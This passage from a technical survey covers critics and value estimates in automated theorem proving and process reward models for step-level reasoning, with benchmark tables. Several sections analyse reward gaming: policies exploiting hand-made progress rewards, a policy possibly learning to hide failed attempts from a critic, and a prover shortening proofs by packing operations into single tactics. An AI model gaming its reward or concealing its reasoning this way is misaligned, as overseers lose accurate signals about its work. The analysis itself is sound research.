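The search adds this 0.06 to a running total for the tactic that split the theorem. If earlier visits produced 0.20 and 0.10, the new average is *Q* = 0.36/3 = 0.12. If the next visit solves A2, that visit's value is 0.6 and the average rises to 0.24. The average still includes estimates from before A2 was solved, so it adjusts slowly.

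Subgoals are separate tasks that the prover must all complete, unlike the successive steps of a written solution. Multiplying their values is therefore reasonable if success on one subgoal is independent of success on another.

### When subgoals are not independent

Lample and colleagues state that they assume independence between subgoals "for simplicity". Suppose two subgoals both need the same lemma, and the policy has an even chance of finding it. If it finds the lemma, it can close both subgoals, and if not, it can close neither. Each subgoal then has a value of 0.5. Multiplying the two values gives 0.25, but the true chance of closing both is 0.5. With five such subgoals, the product drops to about 0.03, while the true chance remains 0.5.

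This can change how the search ranks tactics. If another tactic leaves a single subgoal with a value of 0.4, the product rule ranks it above the split into two, even though the split is more likely to succeed. The rule therefore undervalues tactics that break a problem into related pieces, and related pieces are common in mathematics.

Dependence can also make the product too high. To show that some number is greater than 3 and less than 5, a prover may leave the number blank for now and create the subgoals *x* > 3 and *x* < 5. Each is easy alone, since 10 satisfies the first and 0 satisfies the second, but the proof needs one number that satisfies both. Lean calls such a blank a *metavariable*. Lample and colleagues keep subgoals that share a metavariable together as a single goal, which the critic scores as a whole.

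That removes the cases in which one solution can rule out another. Subgoals that only need the same lemma share no blank, so the search still separates them and multiplies their scores, which treats their chances of being proved as independent. The formula of Kaliszyk and colleagues and the sibling product in GPT-f depend on the same assumption.

### How to label a goal that the search did not settle

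Lample and colleagues train the critic on goals from finished searches. The target is 1 for a solved goal and 0 for an invalid one. For an unsolved goal that the search visited often enough, the target is the search's own running estimate, *Q* for the tactic that the search rates best. In the example above, the theorem would get a target of 0.24 if the search stopped there.

GPT-f's rule would give it 0. Lample and colleagues compared their *soft* targets with *hard* targets that follow this rule, and with a search that has no critic and assigns 0.5 to every open goal. The search without a critic still multiplies the scores of the open goals, so a partial proof with three open goals scores 0.125 and one with a single open goal scores 0.5. It is in effect a goal counter like the one in rlCoP, so the comparison measures what a critic adds to counting.

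They ran it on Metamath and on *Equations*, a simpler setting they built for proving identities and inequalities. For Metamath, the table gives the share of held-out theorems that the system proved in at least one of eight searches. For *Equations*, it gives the share of 160 textbook-style identities, such as cosh(3*x*) = 4cosh³(*x*) − 3cosh(*x*), that the system proved at some point during training.

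| Version | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Critic with soft targets | 57.4% | 78.1% |
| No critic | 52.2% | 65.6% |
| Critic with hard targets | 57.4% | 63.1% |

The critic helped on both Metamath and Equations when it was trained with soft targets. Hard targets worked just as well on Metamath, but on Equations they produced a critic that was worse than none. Lample and colleagues conclude that giving every unsolved goal a target of zero is too pessimistic.

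A likely reason for the difference is how far the policy had to improve. Before it trained on its own searches, the system could already prove more than half of the Metamath test theorems in eight attempts. It never proved more than 36% of the identities, however many attempts it made, but after a longer training run it eventually proved 91.3% of them. At least half of the identities were therefore provable but beyond the early searches, and the hard rule labels such statements 0. A failed search is poor evidence that a statement is unprovable, particularly when the problems are hard for the current policy.

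A zero is less misleading if it only means that this policy failed within this budget. The budget is still a problem, because the critic influences how the search allocates it. A goal with a low score gets fewer visits, so the search is less likely to prove it, and under the hard rule that failure trains the critic to score similar goals low. Soft targets weaken this loop because a goal that the search has barely examined doesn't drop to zero. They don't remove the loop, because they include the critic's own earlier estimates. If the critic overrates a kind of goal that the search never settles, the targets for those goals will stay too high.

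The search marks a goal as invalid when every tactic sampled from the policy has failed. A provable goal can therefore be marked invalid, and get the target 0, if its proof begins with a tactic that the policy didn't propose.

### AlphaProof's count of remaining steps

AlphaProof, a Lean prover from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after two to three days of computation on each. Its critic predicts the length of the remaining proof rather than the probability of finding one (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

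Each tactic has a reward of −1, and the critic predicts the total remaining reward. If the rest of the proof is a single chain of 12 tactics, the correct prediction is −12. When a goal splits into independent subgoals, the total is the minimum over the subgoals, so only the longest branch counts. In the short Lean proof above, `induction k` leaves one subgoal that needs one tactic and another that needs two. The correct value is −2 at that point and −3 at the original goal, although the whole proof has four tactics.

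When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof uses the minimum value among the subgoals, which belongs to the one with the longest proof. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule over adding up the branches because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty, while a sum would favour the proof with the fewest tactics overall. Suppose that one tactic leaves subgoals of 5 and 5 steps, and another leaves subgoals of 1 and 8. AlphaProof's rule favours the even split because its longest branch has 5 steps instead of 8, whereas a sum would favour the uneven split, which has 9 steps in total instead of 10.

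During the search, a prediction of *d* remaining steps becomes a score of γ^(d−1), where γ is a discount that the supplement by Hubert and colleagues lists as 0.99. One remaining step scores 1, thirty score 0.75 and a hundred score 0.37. Seven years earlier, rlCoP used almost exactly these labels for successful attempts. An untried tactic starts with the value predicted for its parent minus 32, as if it added 32 steps to the proof, so the search tends to stay with tactics that already look good.

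When several subgoals are open, the search favors the one that looks hardest, because closing an easy subgoal is no use if a hard one turns out to have no proof. If the critic predicts 4 steps for one subgoal and 30 for another, their scores are 0.97 and 0.75. The search ranks subgoals by one minus the score, so it puts the 30-step subgoal first.

Unlike the product, the minimum doesn't penalise a shared lemma twice. Adding a subgoal no harder than the hardest one leaves the value unchanged. But this also means that ten five-step subgoals get the same value as one, although the ten take more work and offer more chances to fail.

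Hubert and colleagues filter failed attempts out of AlphaProof's training data, so no goal gets a low label just because the search gave up on it. According to their supplement, the number of search simulations allowed for a statement starts at 250 and grows by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000. If a statement remains unsolved after eight attempts, the system selects it less often but doesn't drop it.

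The critic learns only from goals that the prover managed to prove, so it estimates how long a proof will be if the search finds one. A false goal has no correct length, so the critic can only extrapolate from true goals. For hard goals, the predicted lengths may be too short, because the proofs that the search finds are probably shorter than the ones it misses.

It is hard to say how much the critic contributes to AlphaProof's results. With two minutes of computation per problem on a single Google AI chip, AlphaProof proved 96.3% of a corrected version of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, while HyperTree Proof Search proved 41.0% of the original. But AlphaProof's network has five times as many parameters, and it trained on about 80 million formal statements. Its training also gives the critic's errors only a thousandth of the weight of the policy's errors, but the two kinds of error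 are on different scales, so the low weight doesn't by itself mean that the critic is unimportant.

AlphaProof checks whether a statement is false by trying to prove its negation. In about half of its training attempts, it tries to disprove the statement. When a disproof succeeds, the system has a checked proof that the statement is false, which a search that ran out of time would not provide, and it stops working on that statement.

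Results from the Olympiad show how often that works. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For each of these problems, Hubert and colleagues had a language model suggest 500 answers, then gave AlphaProof up to ten minutes to refute each answer. It refuted 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6, the hardest in the competition. For Problem 6, AlphaProof's failure to refute an answer was therefore almost no evidence that the answer was right.

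## Later critics for proof search and what carries over to reasoning in words

AlphaProof's results leave it unclear how much its critic helps. Several smaller provers give better evidence, because their developers ran the same policy with and without a critic. In most of these tests, the prover with a critic proved a few more theorems or used somewhat less computation, but improving the policy helped more.

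### HunyuanProver's estimate of the remaining steps

*HUNYUANPROVER* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover from Tencent that mostly uses *best-first search*. The program picks the unexpanded proof state with the highest score, the policy proposes eight tactics for it, Lean tries them, and the resulting states are added to the queue. The team compared three sources for the score.

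*Policy confidence* is the average log-probability that the policy assigned to the words and symbols of the tactic that led to the state. It does not require a critic.

The process reward model estimates whether the policy can complete the proof from a given state. Each state's training label is +1 if the state led to a finished proof during a search and −1 if it did not. GPT-f used the same pessimistic rule.

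The *distance critic* predicts how many steps remain, starting with a rough range and then narrowing it. For example, if the scale ran from 1 to 8 instead of to 64 and the right number were 6, the critic would predict 5–8, then 5–6, then 6. The search compares two states by their rough ranges first, so an error in the exact number matters only when both states look about equally far from a proof.

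On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, the final version proved 158 with policy confidence and 167 with the distance critic, using the same number of search steps and tactics. An earlier version proved 153 and 160, respectively, and 162 with the process reward model. The team ran the process reward model only with Monte Carlo tree search, so its effect can't be separated from that of the search method. The distance critic found more of the long proofs, although it took more steps on some of the easiest theorems.

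### QEDCartographer's return to an earlier branch

Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2024), in *QEDCartographer*, built a critic for Coq, a proof assistant that engineers use to verify software. They kept the tactic predictor of an earlier prover, Proverbot9001, which follows its most probable tactics to a fixed depth before it backtracks. QEDCartographer instead uses A* search, which adds the steps taken to the critic's estimate of the steps remaining and extends the partial proof with the lowest total.

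Their example is the theorem that *n* + 0 = *n* for every natural number *n*. The predictor gives a probability of 52% to `intros`, which only names the variable, and 21% to `induction n`. The critic estimates a total length of 4.0 steps after `intros` and 6.0 after `induction n`, so the search tries `intros` first. The three continuations from there get estimates of 7.2, 6.1 and 7.6, all above 6.0, so the search goes back to `induction n` and finishes the proof. The critic's first estimate was wrong, but the detour used little computation. Proverbot9001 is still exploring the tactics below `intros` when the example's short time limit runs out.

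Sanchez-Stern and colleagues trained their critic on the number of steps in successful proofs rather than use hand-made rewards for progress, which a policy can exploit. A reward for simpler goals could teach the policy to run `exfalso`, which replaces any goal with "False". A penalty for errors could teach it to repeat `simpl`, which never fails and may achieve nothing. In their method, a goal that needs *d* steps has the value γ^d, and the value of several goals is the product of their individual values. With γ = 0.9, a one-step goal (0.90) and a five-step goal (0.59) have a combined value of 0.53, the same as a six-step goal. Multiplying the values therefore counts the steps on all branches, whereas AlphaProof counts only those on the longest branch.

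QEDCartographer proved 21.4% of 12,161 test theorems from open-source Coq projects, compared with 19.8% for Proverbot9001. It proved 271 theorems that Proverbot9001 missed and missed 87 that Proverbot9001 proved. The two tools differ in their search method as well as in how they score partial proofs. A cleaner test, on theorems about the verified C compiler CompCert, compared two versions that both used best-first search. The version with the critic proved 22% more theorems than the version that ranked partial proofs by the product of their tactic probabilities.

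Another test removed backtracking, so the prover applied the top-ranked tactic at each step. The test used 3,743 CompCert goals that the prover could have proved with the available tactics if guided by a perfect critic. It proved 97.6% of them when the critic ranked the tactics and 92.8% when the tactic predictor did.

### Choosing which failed proof to repair

Many recent provers write a whole proof at once instead of one tactic at a time. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained two such provers to repair their own failed proofs. Each node in the search tree is a complete failed proof with Lean's error messages. At every step, the search either generates a new proof or picks an earlier failed one to repair, and a critic guides the choice.

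The critic learns from ranked pairs. Within a chain of repairs that ended in a proof, each later attempt ranks above each earlier one. A fresh start ranks above every failed attempt outside the successful chains, which trains the critic to score a fresh start above repairs that lead nowhere. These labels are crude, because a repair that temporarily made the proof worse still ranks above the attempt before it if the chain ended in a proof, and a promising attempt ranks below a fresh start if no later repair succeeded within the budget. The program picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(score), so a score one point higher makes an option about 2.7 times as likely, and no option's probability drops to zero.

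Picking with the critic was compared with picking at random on PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from a North American university competition. With 256 attempts per problem, an 8-billion-parameter prover solved 25 problems with the critic and 21 without it, and a 32-billion-parameter prover solved 110 with it and 104 without. With 64 attempts, the larger prover solved 63 either way. On a set of undergraduate theorems, the smaller prover did slightly worse with the critic.

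Learning to repair proofs mattered far more than choosing which proof to repair. The larger prover solved 44 PutnamBench problems after extra training on direct proofs alone, and 104 after training on repairs, even when the proofs to repair were chosen at random.

### VERITAS and the cost of giving up early

Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026) use a prompted general-purpose language model as the critic in *VERITAS*. The model was not trained to score proofs, and they list a trained critic as future work. VERITAS first samples five whole proofs. If Lean rejects them all, VERITAS keeps the verified steps before each error as a partial proof and searches from there. The critic estimates the chance of completing each partial proof in a few more steps, and VERITAS drops any that score below 0.05.

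The critic also reads the failed attempts and estimates the chance that the search will succeed. If that estimate is below 0.1, the theorem gets two rounds of search instead of ten. The table adds up the results for the two language models that Acharya and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

| Estimated chance of success | Theorems | Proved | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 52 | 3 | 6% |
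| 0.1 to 0.3 | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| 0.6 or more | 31 | 25 | 81% |

The critic separates hopeless theorems from promising ones well, but its middle estimates are much too low. The smaller budget could have lowered the share in the first row, though three other search methods spent their full budgets on the same theorems and proved at most two with either model. In 21 cases the critic judged a theorem false as stated, and the prover later proved one of those theorems.

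Removing the critic raised the number of proved theorems from 212 to 213 with Haiku 5.5 and from 202 to 207 with GPT-6 Luna, but it also raised the cost of the search by 41% and 26%, respectively. Three runs of the full system proved 212 to 214 theorems with Haiku and 202 to 204 with Luna, so the one-theorem difference with Haiku is within the normal variation between runs, while the five-theorem difference with Luna may be a real loss from using the critic. The critic saves money by stopping the search on some theorems, a few of which could have been proved.

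### Strong provers without a critic

Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, argue that a good enough policy doesn't need a critic. Their prover, from ByteDance, ranks each state by

score = (log *p*_1 + ... + log *p*_L) / L^α,

where *p*_1 to *p*_L are the policy's probabilities for the L tactics that led to the state, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0, this is the cumulative log-probability that GPT-f's critic had beaten, which favours short partial proofs. If every tactic has a probability of 0.5, a path of four tactics scores −2.8 and a path of sixteen scores −11.1. With α = 0.5 the scores are −1.4 and −2.8, so the longer path has a better chance of getting further attention. The policy also trains on Lean's error messages, which teach it to avoid tactics that fail.

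BFS-Prover proved 70.8% of the miniF2F test problems in its main setting, compared with 68.4% for HunyuanProver with its distance critic. BFS-Prover could generate up to 2.46 million tactics per problem, and HunyuanProver up to 1.92 million. Xin and colleagues object that a critic roughly doubles the number of model calls, which would put HunyuanProver's total at 3.84 million. But a call that returns a score can take much less computation than one that writes a tactic. The two policies also had different training data, and Xin and colleagues report no run of BFS-Prover with a critic. Their result shows that a prover can do well without a critic, though adding one might still have helped.

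The successor system keeps best-first search and reached 95.08% on the same test, according to *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025). In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) list two provers that write whole proofs. These have 4 and 8 billion parameters and proved 86.1% and 84.6% of the miniF2F test problems in 32 attempts each. Their own prover, Reaper-1, combines a critic with tree search and proved 79.9%, but it has only 1.7 billion parameters. The budgets aren't comparable either, since one attempt is one written proof for the other two provers and a search of up to 8,192 simulations for Reaper-1.

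### Comparisons at equal compute

Wang, Ren and colleagues also ran one of the most direct tests of a critic, using Reaper-1, which follows AlphaProof's design. Its critic predicts how many tactics remain, and they set every prediction to zero while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Reaper-1 proved 195 of the 244 miniF2F problems with the critic and 193 without it. On the 193 problems both versions solved, proofs averaged 16.5 tactics with the critic and 17.4 without.

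The test probably understates the critic's contribution. Reaper-1 already proved 188 problems with a sixteenth of the simulations, so the budget was generous, and a critic matters less when the search can explore many branches. The policy had also trained on proofs from critic-guided searches, so it still benefited from the critic after the team switched the critic off.

| Prover | Without critic | With critic | What the developers held equal |
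|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanProver | 158 of 244 | 167 of 244 | Search steps and tactics per step |
| Repair prover, 8 billion parameters | 21 of 660 | 25 of 660 | Proofs written |
| Repair prover, 32 billion parameters | 104 of 660 | 110 of 660 | Proofs written |
| Reaper-1 | 193 of 244 | 195 of 244 | Search simulations |
| VERITAS, Haiku 5.5 | 213 of 244 | 212 of 244 | Search limits, but the critic cut the cost by 29% |
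| VERITAS, GPT-6 Luna | 207 of 244 | 202 of 244 | Search limits, but the critic cut the cost by 21% |

None of these comparisons gives the version without a critic the extra computation that the critic uses. The repair provers come closest to equal compute, because their critic takes less than 0.1% of the running time. In the VERITAS test, the version without a critic spent more and proved slightly more, so the result does not show which version would prove more at the same price.

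The relative gains tend to be smaller for stronger policies. The critic added 22% in QEDCartographer's best-first test, 19% for the smaller repair prover, 6% for the larger one and 1% for Reaper-1. The tests differ too much to establish a trend, but one is plausible because a strong policy usually proposes a good tactic or proof early, which leaves less room for the critic to improve the result.

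### When an accurate critic makes a prover succeed

Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, analyze mathematically how a critic's errors affect a prover. In logic, a statement is provable if a proof exists. They study *statistical provability*, the chance that a particular prover finds a verified proof within a fixed number of calls to the proof assistant, on the kind of problems it receives.

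Their prover scores the candidate tactics at each state, applies the one with the highest score, and never goes back. The true value of a tactic is the chance of success if an ideal prover took over after it. Suppose that no score is off by more than ε. The critic may then overrate a bad tactic by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so a single choice can lower the chance of success by at most 2ε. Adding up these losses over the whole attempt gives

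(best possible success rate) − (prover's success rate) ≤ 2ε*L*,

where *L* is the average number of calls the prover makes before it succeeds or runs out of budget. If ε is 0.01 and *L* is 10, the prover loses at most 20 percentage points. If *L* is 40, the limit is 80 points, which guarantees almost nothing. The formula is more useful for seeing what helps, such as lemmas that shorten proofs, than for predicting a success rate.

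The limit is also loose for exact proof states. The proof assistant always responds to a tactic in the same way, so a state's true value is 1 if an ideal prover can finish within the budget and 0 if it can't. A critic whose scores were always off by less than 0.5 would never score a dead end above a provable state, and the harmful errors are those large enough to reverse that order.

The guarantee depends on several conditions. The policy has to propose at least one tactic that keeps the best chance of success, because the critic can only choose among proposed tactics. In the *n* + 0 = *n* example, the predictor never suggests induction after `intros`, so no critic could make that branch succeed. States that the critic treats as similar must also have similar chances of success, which is hard to meet in formal mathematics, where a small change can make a true goal false.

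The training examples must cover the states the prover will visit. QEDCartographer's critic, for example, trained on goals whose human proofs took three to five steps, so its estimates for much longer proofs are extrapolations. If further training leads the policy to states the examples don't cover, the guarantee no longer applies.

The theory also assumes that each example has many labels, all from continuations by an ideal prover. In practice, labels come from the current prover, and Sonoda and colleagues count the resulting bias as part of ε. Their main result leaves out backtracking, so it doesn't reflect that real searches can recover from some mistakes. QEDCartographer, for example, recovered from its first wrong estimate because it could still return to `induction n`.

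### A search tree and a written transcript

The following comparison of proof search and written reasoning is analysis, not an experimental result. Some lessons from proof search apply directly to written reasoning. In both, a partial solution's value depends on the policy that will continue it, failed attempts give pessimistic labels, and a critic becomes less reliable on unfamiliar material.

The role of the checker doesn't carry over to reasoning in words. Lean's kernel determines whether a proof is accepted, so a wrong critic can waste computation or make the prover miss a theorem, but it can't certify a false theorem or invalidate a correct proof. When VERITAS's critic labeled a provable theorem false, the prover still proved it and Lean accepted the proof. If a critic gives the highest score to a wrong solution in ordinary prose, there is no kernel to reject it.

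Records also differ between the two settings. If two routes lead to the same Lean state, a critic that reads only the state gives both the same score, no matter how many dead ends the search met. In the *n* + 0 = *n* example, the failed continuations of `intros` stay in the search tree while the critic scores the goals under `induction n`. The final proof begins with `induction n` and doesn't include the failed branch.

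A language model that does the same search in a chain of thought writes all its attempts in one continuous text. It might name the variable, expand the definition of addition, abandon that step as unhelpful, and then start an induction. A process reward model that scores the induction also receives the failed attempt as input, because it is part of the prefix, and may give the induction a low score even if the induction is correct.

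Formal proofs can also have this problem if there is no search tree. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats a proof as a single script that the policy writes from top to bottom. Under its assumptions, the chance of success rises with each valid step, drops to zero at the first error and stays there. This pattern matches first-error labels and makes sense when the policy, unlike a writer of prose, can't delete or retract a bad line.

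An experiment on formal proofs suggests that a long transcript also hurts the policy. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, compared a search that handles each subgoal in a separate, shorter conversation with an agent that keeps the whole proof and every compiler message in one conversation. Both used the same language model and a budget of $3 per problem on 80 PutnamBench problems. With the price of repeated text standardised, the search solved 96.3% of the problems and the agent 80.0%. At the prices the team actually paid, the agent solved 86.3%.

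The agent read 42.0 million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with 17.9 million for the search, and Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to the search's shorter contexts. LEVER also predicts how much work unfinished subgoals will take, but these predictions rarely led it to reject a plan for one that required less work. The experiment measures the burden a long transcript places on the policy, so it can't show how a critic would score one.

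Failed attempts can still help the model that writes the next one. VERITAS's policy proved four fewer theorems with Haiku 5.5 and five fewer with GPT-6 Luna when Acharya and colleagues hid the rejected attempts and Lean's messages from it. When the critic ranks partial proofs, its prompt contains only the theorem, the verified steps and the remaining goal. The policy can therefore use failed attempts without those attempts lowering the score of the next partial proof. Removing retracted text before scoring, as Jia and colleagues suggest for prose, would have a similar effect.

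### Backtracking and the incentive to hide it

A proof critic does not have to score backtracking as text, because the search program does the backtracking. The results from theorem proving are therefore evidence that a model can learn to estimate which partial proofs are worth pursuing, but not that a critic will fairly score a solution containing both a mistake and its correction. A critic could be excellent at judging partial proofs and still mark down every sentence that introduces a correction, such as one beginning with "wait".

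A prover also gains nothing by hiding a failed branch, because the branch doesn't lower the score of the successful one and isn't part of the proof that the kernel checks. Reaper-1's policy trains only on tactics from verified proofs, so it gets no penalty for dead ends elsewhere in the tree. But if a critic marks down failed attempts in prose, a policy trained on its scores can score higher by leaving those attempts out. Results from proof search can't show whether language models learn to do this.

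However, provers adapt to whatever their training penalizes. Reaper-1's training counts each tactic as one step, and late in training the team kept at most two proofs per theorem, those with the fewest steps. On 151 theorems that the prover could solve before, during and after this training, the average proof fell from 21.7 tactics to 5.2. But the median tactic grew from 19 to 66 characters, and the median time Lean needed to run one rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds. Wang, Ren and colleagues think the prover also learned to find more useful intermediate results, but part of the apparent shortening came from packing several operations into one tactic.

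## Measuring whether a step-level critic is reliable

No proof checker can reject a wrong argument written in prose, so developers need to know how far they can trust the critic. Four tests help measure this, and a critic can pass one and fail another.

*Error finding* means giving wrong steps low scores and sound steps high ones. *Calibration* means that predicted chances match observed rates. If a calibrated critic gives many prefixes a score of 0.7, about 70% of them should lead to a right answer. *Ranking* means putting the better of two rival continuations first. *Robustness* means staying accurate when a search or a training run selects whatever scores highest.

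Suppose half of all prefixes have a value of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. A critic that scores every prefix 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. If another critic scores the better prefixes 0.2 and the worse ones 0.1, it ranks them perfectly, but a search that drops prefixes scored below 0.5 would drop them all. VERITAS's critic had a milder form of this second problem. It ranked theorems well, but its middle estimates were much too low.

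Robustness can fail even when the other three look excellent. Suppose one solution in a thousand contains a mistake that makes the critic rate it above every sound solution, and the critic judges all the others correctly. An ordinary test would show 99.9% accuracy, but best-of-1,000 would return one of these flawed solutions 63% of the time.

### What the benchmarks measure

Nearly all published scores measure how well a critic finds errors. Most come from ProcessBench, where a critic has to identify the first mistake in a solution or report that there is none.

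A critic that outputs numbers also needs a cut-off between good and bad steps, and researchers often tune the cut-off separately for each critic. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives several critics the cut-off that maximises their F1 on ProcessBench's grade-school problems, along with whichever classification rule works best there. One of the rules uses the change in score from one step to the next instead of the score itself. Jia and colleagues tuned some of their cut-offs on the MATH problems. With this kind of tuning, halving all of a critic's scores would leave its F1 unchanged, so the result doesn't test calibration.

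PRMBench has 6,216 cases and covers nine kinds of error, which *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes under headings such as simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Its score is the plain average of two F1 values, one for finding correct steps and one for finding wrong steps. This is more lenient than ProcessBench's harmonic mean, which gives 0 to a critic that approves everything. The same critic would get about 46 on PRMBench, so a score in the sixties is less impressive there than it looks. That estimate assumes roughly six steps in seven are correct, judging by the error rates in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026).

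*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the kind of reasoning in which they occur: restating the problem, splitting it into parts, gathering relevant facts, deducing, combining results, or checking earlier work. GPT-4o inserted errors of 20 types into correct solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded cases that were implausible or of the wrong type. On a 10% sample, human annotators agreed with Gemini's decisions 93.3% of the time. The benchmark contains 2,995 flawed solutions and uses the same scoring method as PRMBench.

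The best dedicated critic in that test was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. It scored almost 80 on combining results but less than 60 on splitting a problem into parts. Mistakes in splitting first appear around the third step on average, and mistakes in combining results around the seventh, so this critic is weaker where an early warning would save more work. It also tended to flag errors later than they occurred. *Math-Shepherd*'s critic, by contrast, often flagged correct steps near the start.

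Li, Yu and colleagues also count redundant steps as errors, so a critic can raise its score on their benchmark by marking down steps that a finished argument doesn't need. Both critics and general models were worse at spotting redundant steps than other errors.

All three benchmarks are mostly or entirely mathematical. *LSR-Ben* (2026) adds tests in logic and science, and lists only two open critics trained exclusively on non-mathematical data.

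### Judges trained only on final answers

*Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that two general reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, found errors better than any dedicated critic in the comparison when simply prompted to check solutions. Feng and colleagues say both models were trained with reinforcement learning, without supervision of individual steps. The table combines the paper's ProcessBench results with PRMBench scores from Agrawal and colleagues and Socratic-PRMBench scores from Li, Yu and colleagues.

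| Critic or judge | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Socratic-PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 | – | 73.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.7 | – | 73.8 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | – | – |
| o3-mini | – | – | 75.7 |

These were still among the leading scores in 2026. *GPRM* (2026), from November, lists o1-mini's 87.9 as a reference result, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to be the strongest critic overall in its comparison. On PRMBench, Agrawal and colleagues reached 68.2 with one version of their critic. General models have improved a lot since o1-mini appeared in 2024, so the best judge could probably score above 87.9 now.

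The comparison between judges and critics is uneven because a reasoning model writes a long check before its verdict, while the dedicated critics in the table score in a single pass. DeepSeek-R1 is also much larger than any of them. A separate experiment by Feng and colleagues avoids these problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems, without step labels, and tested it during training. Its ProcessBench F1 rose together with its accuracy at solving problems. On the two easier problem sets, F1 rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, ahead of accuracy, though part of that early rise may only reflect the model learning the required format for its verdicts.

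A single model also judges solutions more accurately on problems it can solve. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary instruction-following model, judged 73% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 31% when it couldn't. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 83% and 72%. Some of the gap exists because harder problems are also harder to judge. Showing Qwen2.5-32B its own solution before it judged raised its average F1 from 45.1 to 63.9, but doing the same for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 slightly lowered their scores.

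Step labels still matter for small critics. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* attributes Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's lead to its large-scale step labels, and a critic trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly. But *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that a critic trained without human labels or answer keys beat a language model judge by 8 to 14 F1 points. The judge was weakest on flawed solutions, especially hard ones.

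Being good at finding errors didn't guarantee that a critic was good at ranking solutions. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen critic picked among up to 64 solutions by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1 to competition problems, it did no better overall than a majority vote. The two models did somewhat better when they scored their own solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, QwQ-32B reached 90.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 86.7% for the majority vote, a difference of one problem out of 30.

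### Why critics approve wrong steps

A single score hides which kind of mistake a critic makes. Agrawal and colleagues compared accuracy on the correct and the wrong steps of PRMBench:

| Critic or judge | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps caught | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 65.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.0 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 64.3 |
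| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 |

The paper's conclusion that critics have a hidden bias towards approval holds for four of the five critics. The fifth, GenPRM, has the opposite bias and rejects almost half of the correct steps. ThinkPRM and GenPRM, which write out a check before giving a verdict, catch more wrong steps than the two critics that only output a score.

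Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias partly to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains several sound steps before its first mistake. Standard training treats each step separately, with a loss of −log *r* for a correct step and −log(1 − *r*) for a wrong one, where *r* is the critic's score. If nothing in a step indicates whether it is correct, the critic minimises its expected loss by giving 0.73, the share of correct steps in the data. That score is well calibrated for PRM800K but above a cut-off of 0.5, so a well-calibrated critic can still approve most of the wrong steps it can't recognise.

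PRISM trains the critic on pairs of steps, one sound and one wrong, that continue the same prefix. If the sound step scores *r*⁺ and the wrong one *r*⁻, the loss is −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), which depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.80, for example, PRISM's loss only widens the gap, whereas the standard loss pushes the 0.80 hard towards zero, which may also lower the critic's scores for the sound reasoning that the two steps share.

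The labels in PRM800K provided about 26,000 such pairs. Using later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations raised the number to about 220,000. For example, in a solution to a quadratic equation, the final root is a wrong continuation if the simplification that leads to it is still missing. These *hard negatives* are difficult because the later step is relevant and may be true. The critic has to learn to judge whether the step follows at this point, but it may also learn to mark down valid shortcuts.

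Training started with pairs that the critic already separated well and moved on to pairs with closer scores. Agrawal and colleagues discarded pairs in which the critic scored the wrong step higher, because they found such pairs too hard to learn from reliably. This excluded the clearest cases of overrating from training.

PRISM lowered Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's false-positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised its false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. Its overall PRMBench score rose from 65.5 to 68.0. Training on the enlarged data with the standard loss lowered the false-positive rate only to 67.0%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement. Raising the original critic's cut-off would also reduce false positives and increase false negatives, but PRISM gave a better trade-off across the cut-offs tested.

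PRMBench has about six correct steps for every wrong one, so even a small rise in the false-negative rate adds many errors. PRISM removed about 2,900 false positives but added nearly 7,000 false negatives, so it made more wrong judgements in total than the critic it started from.

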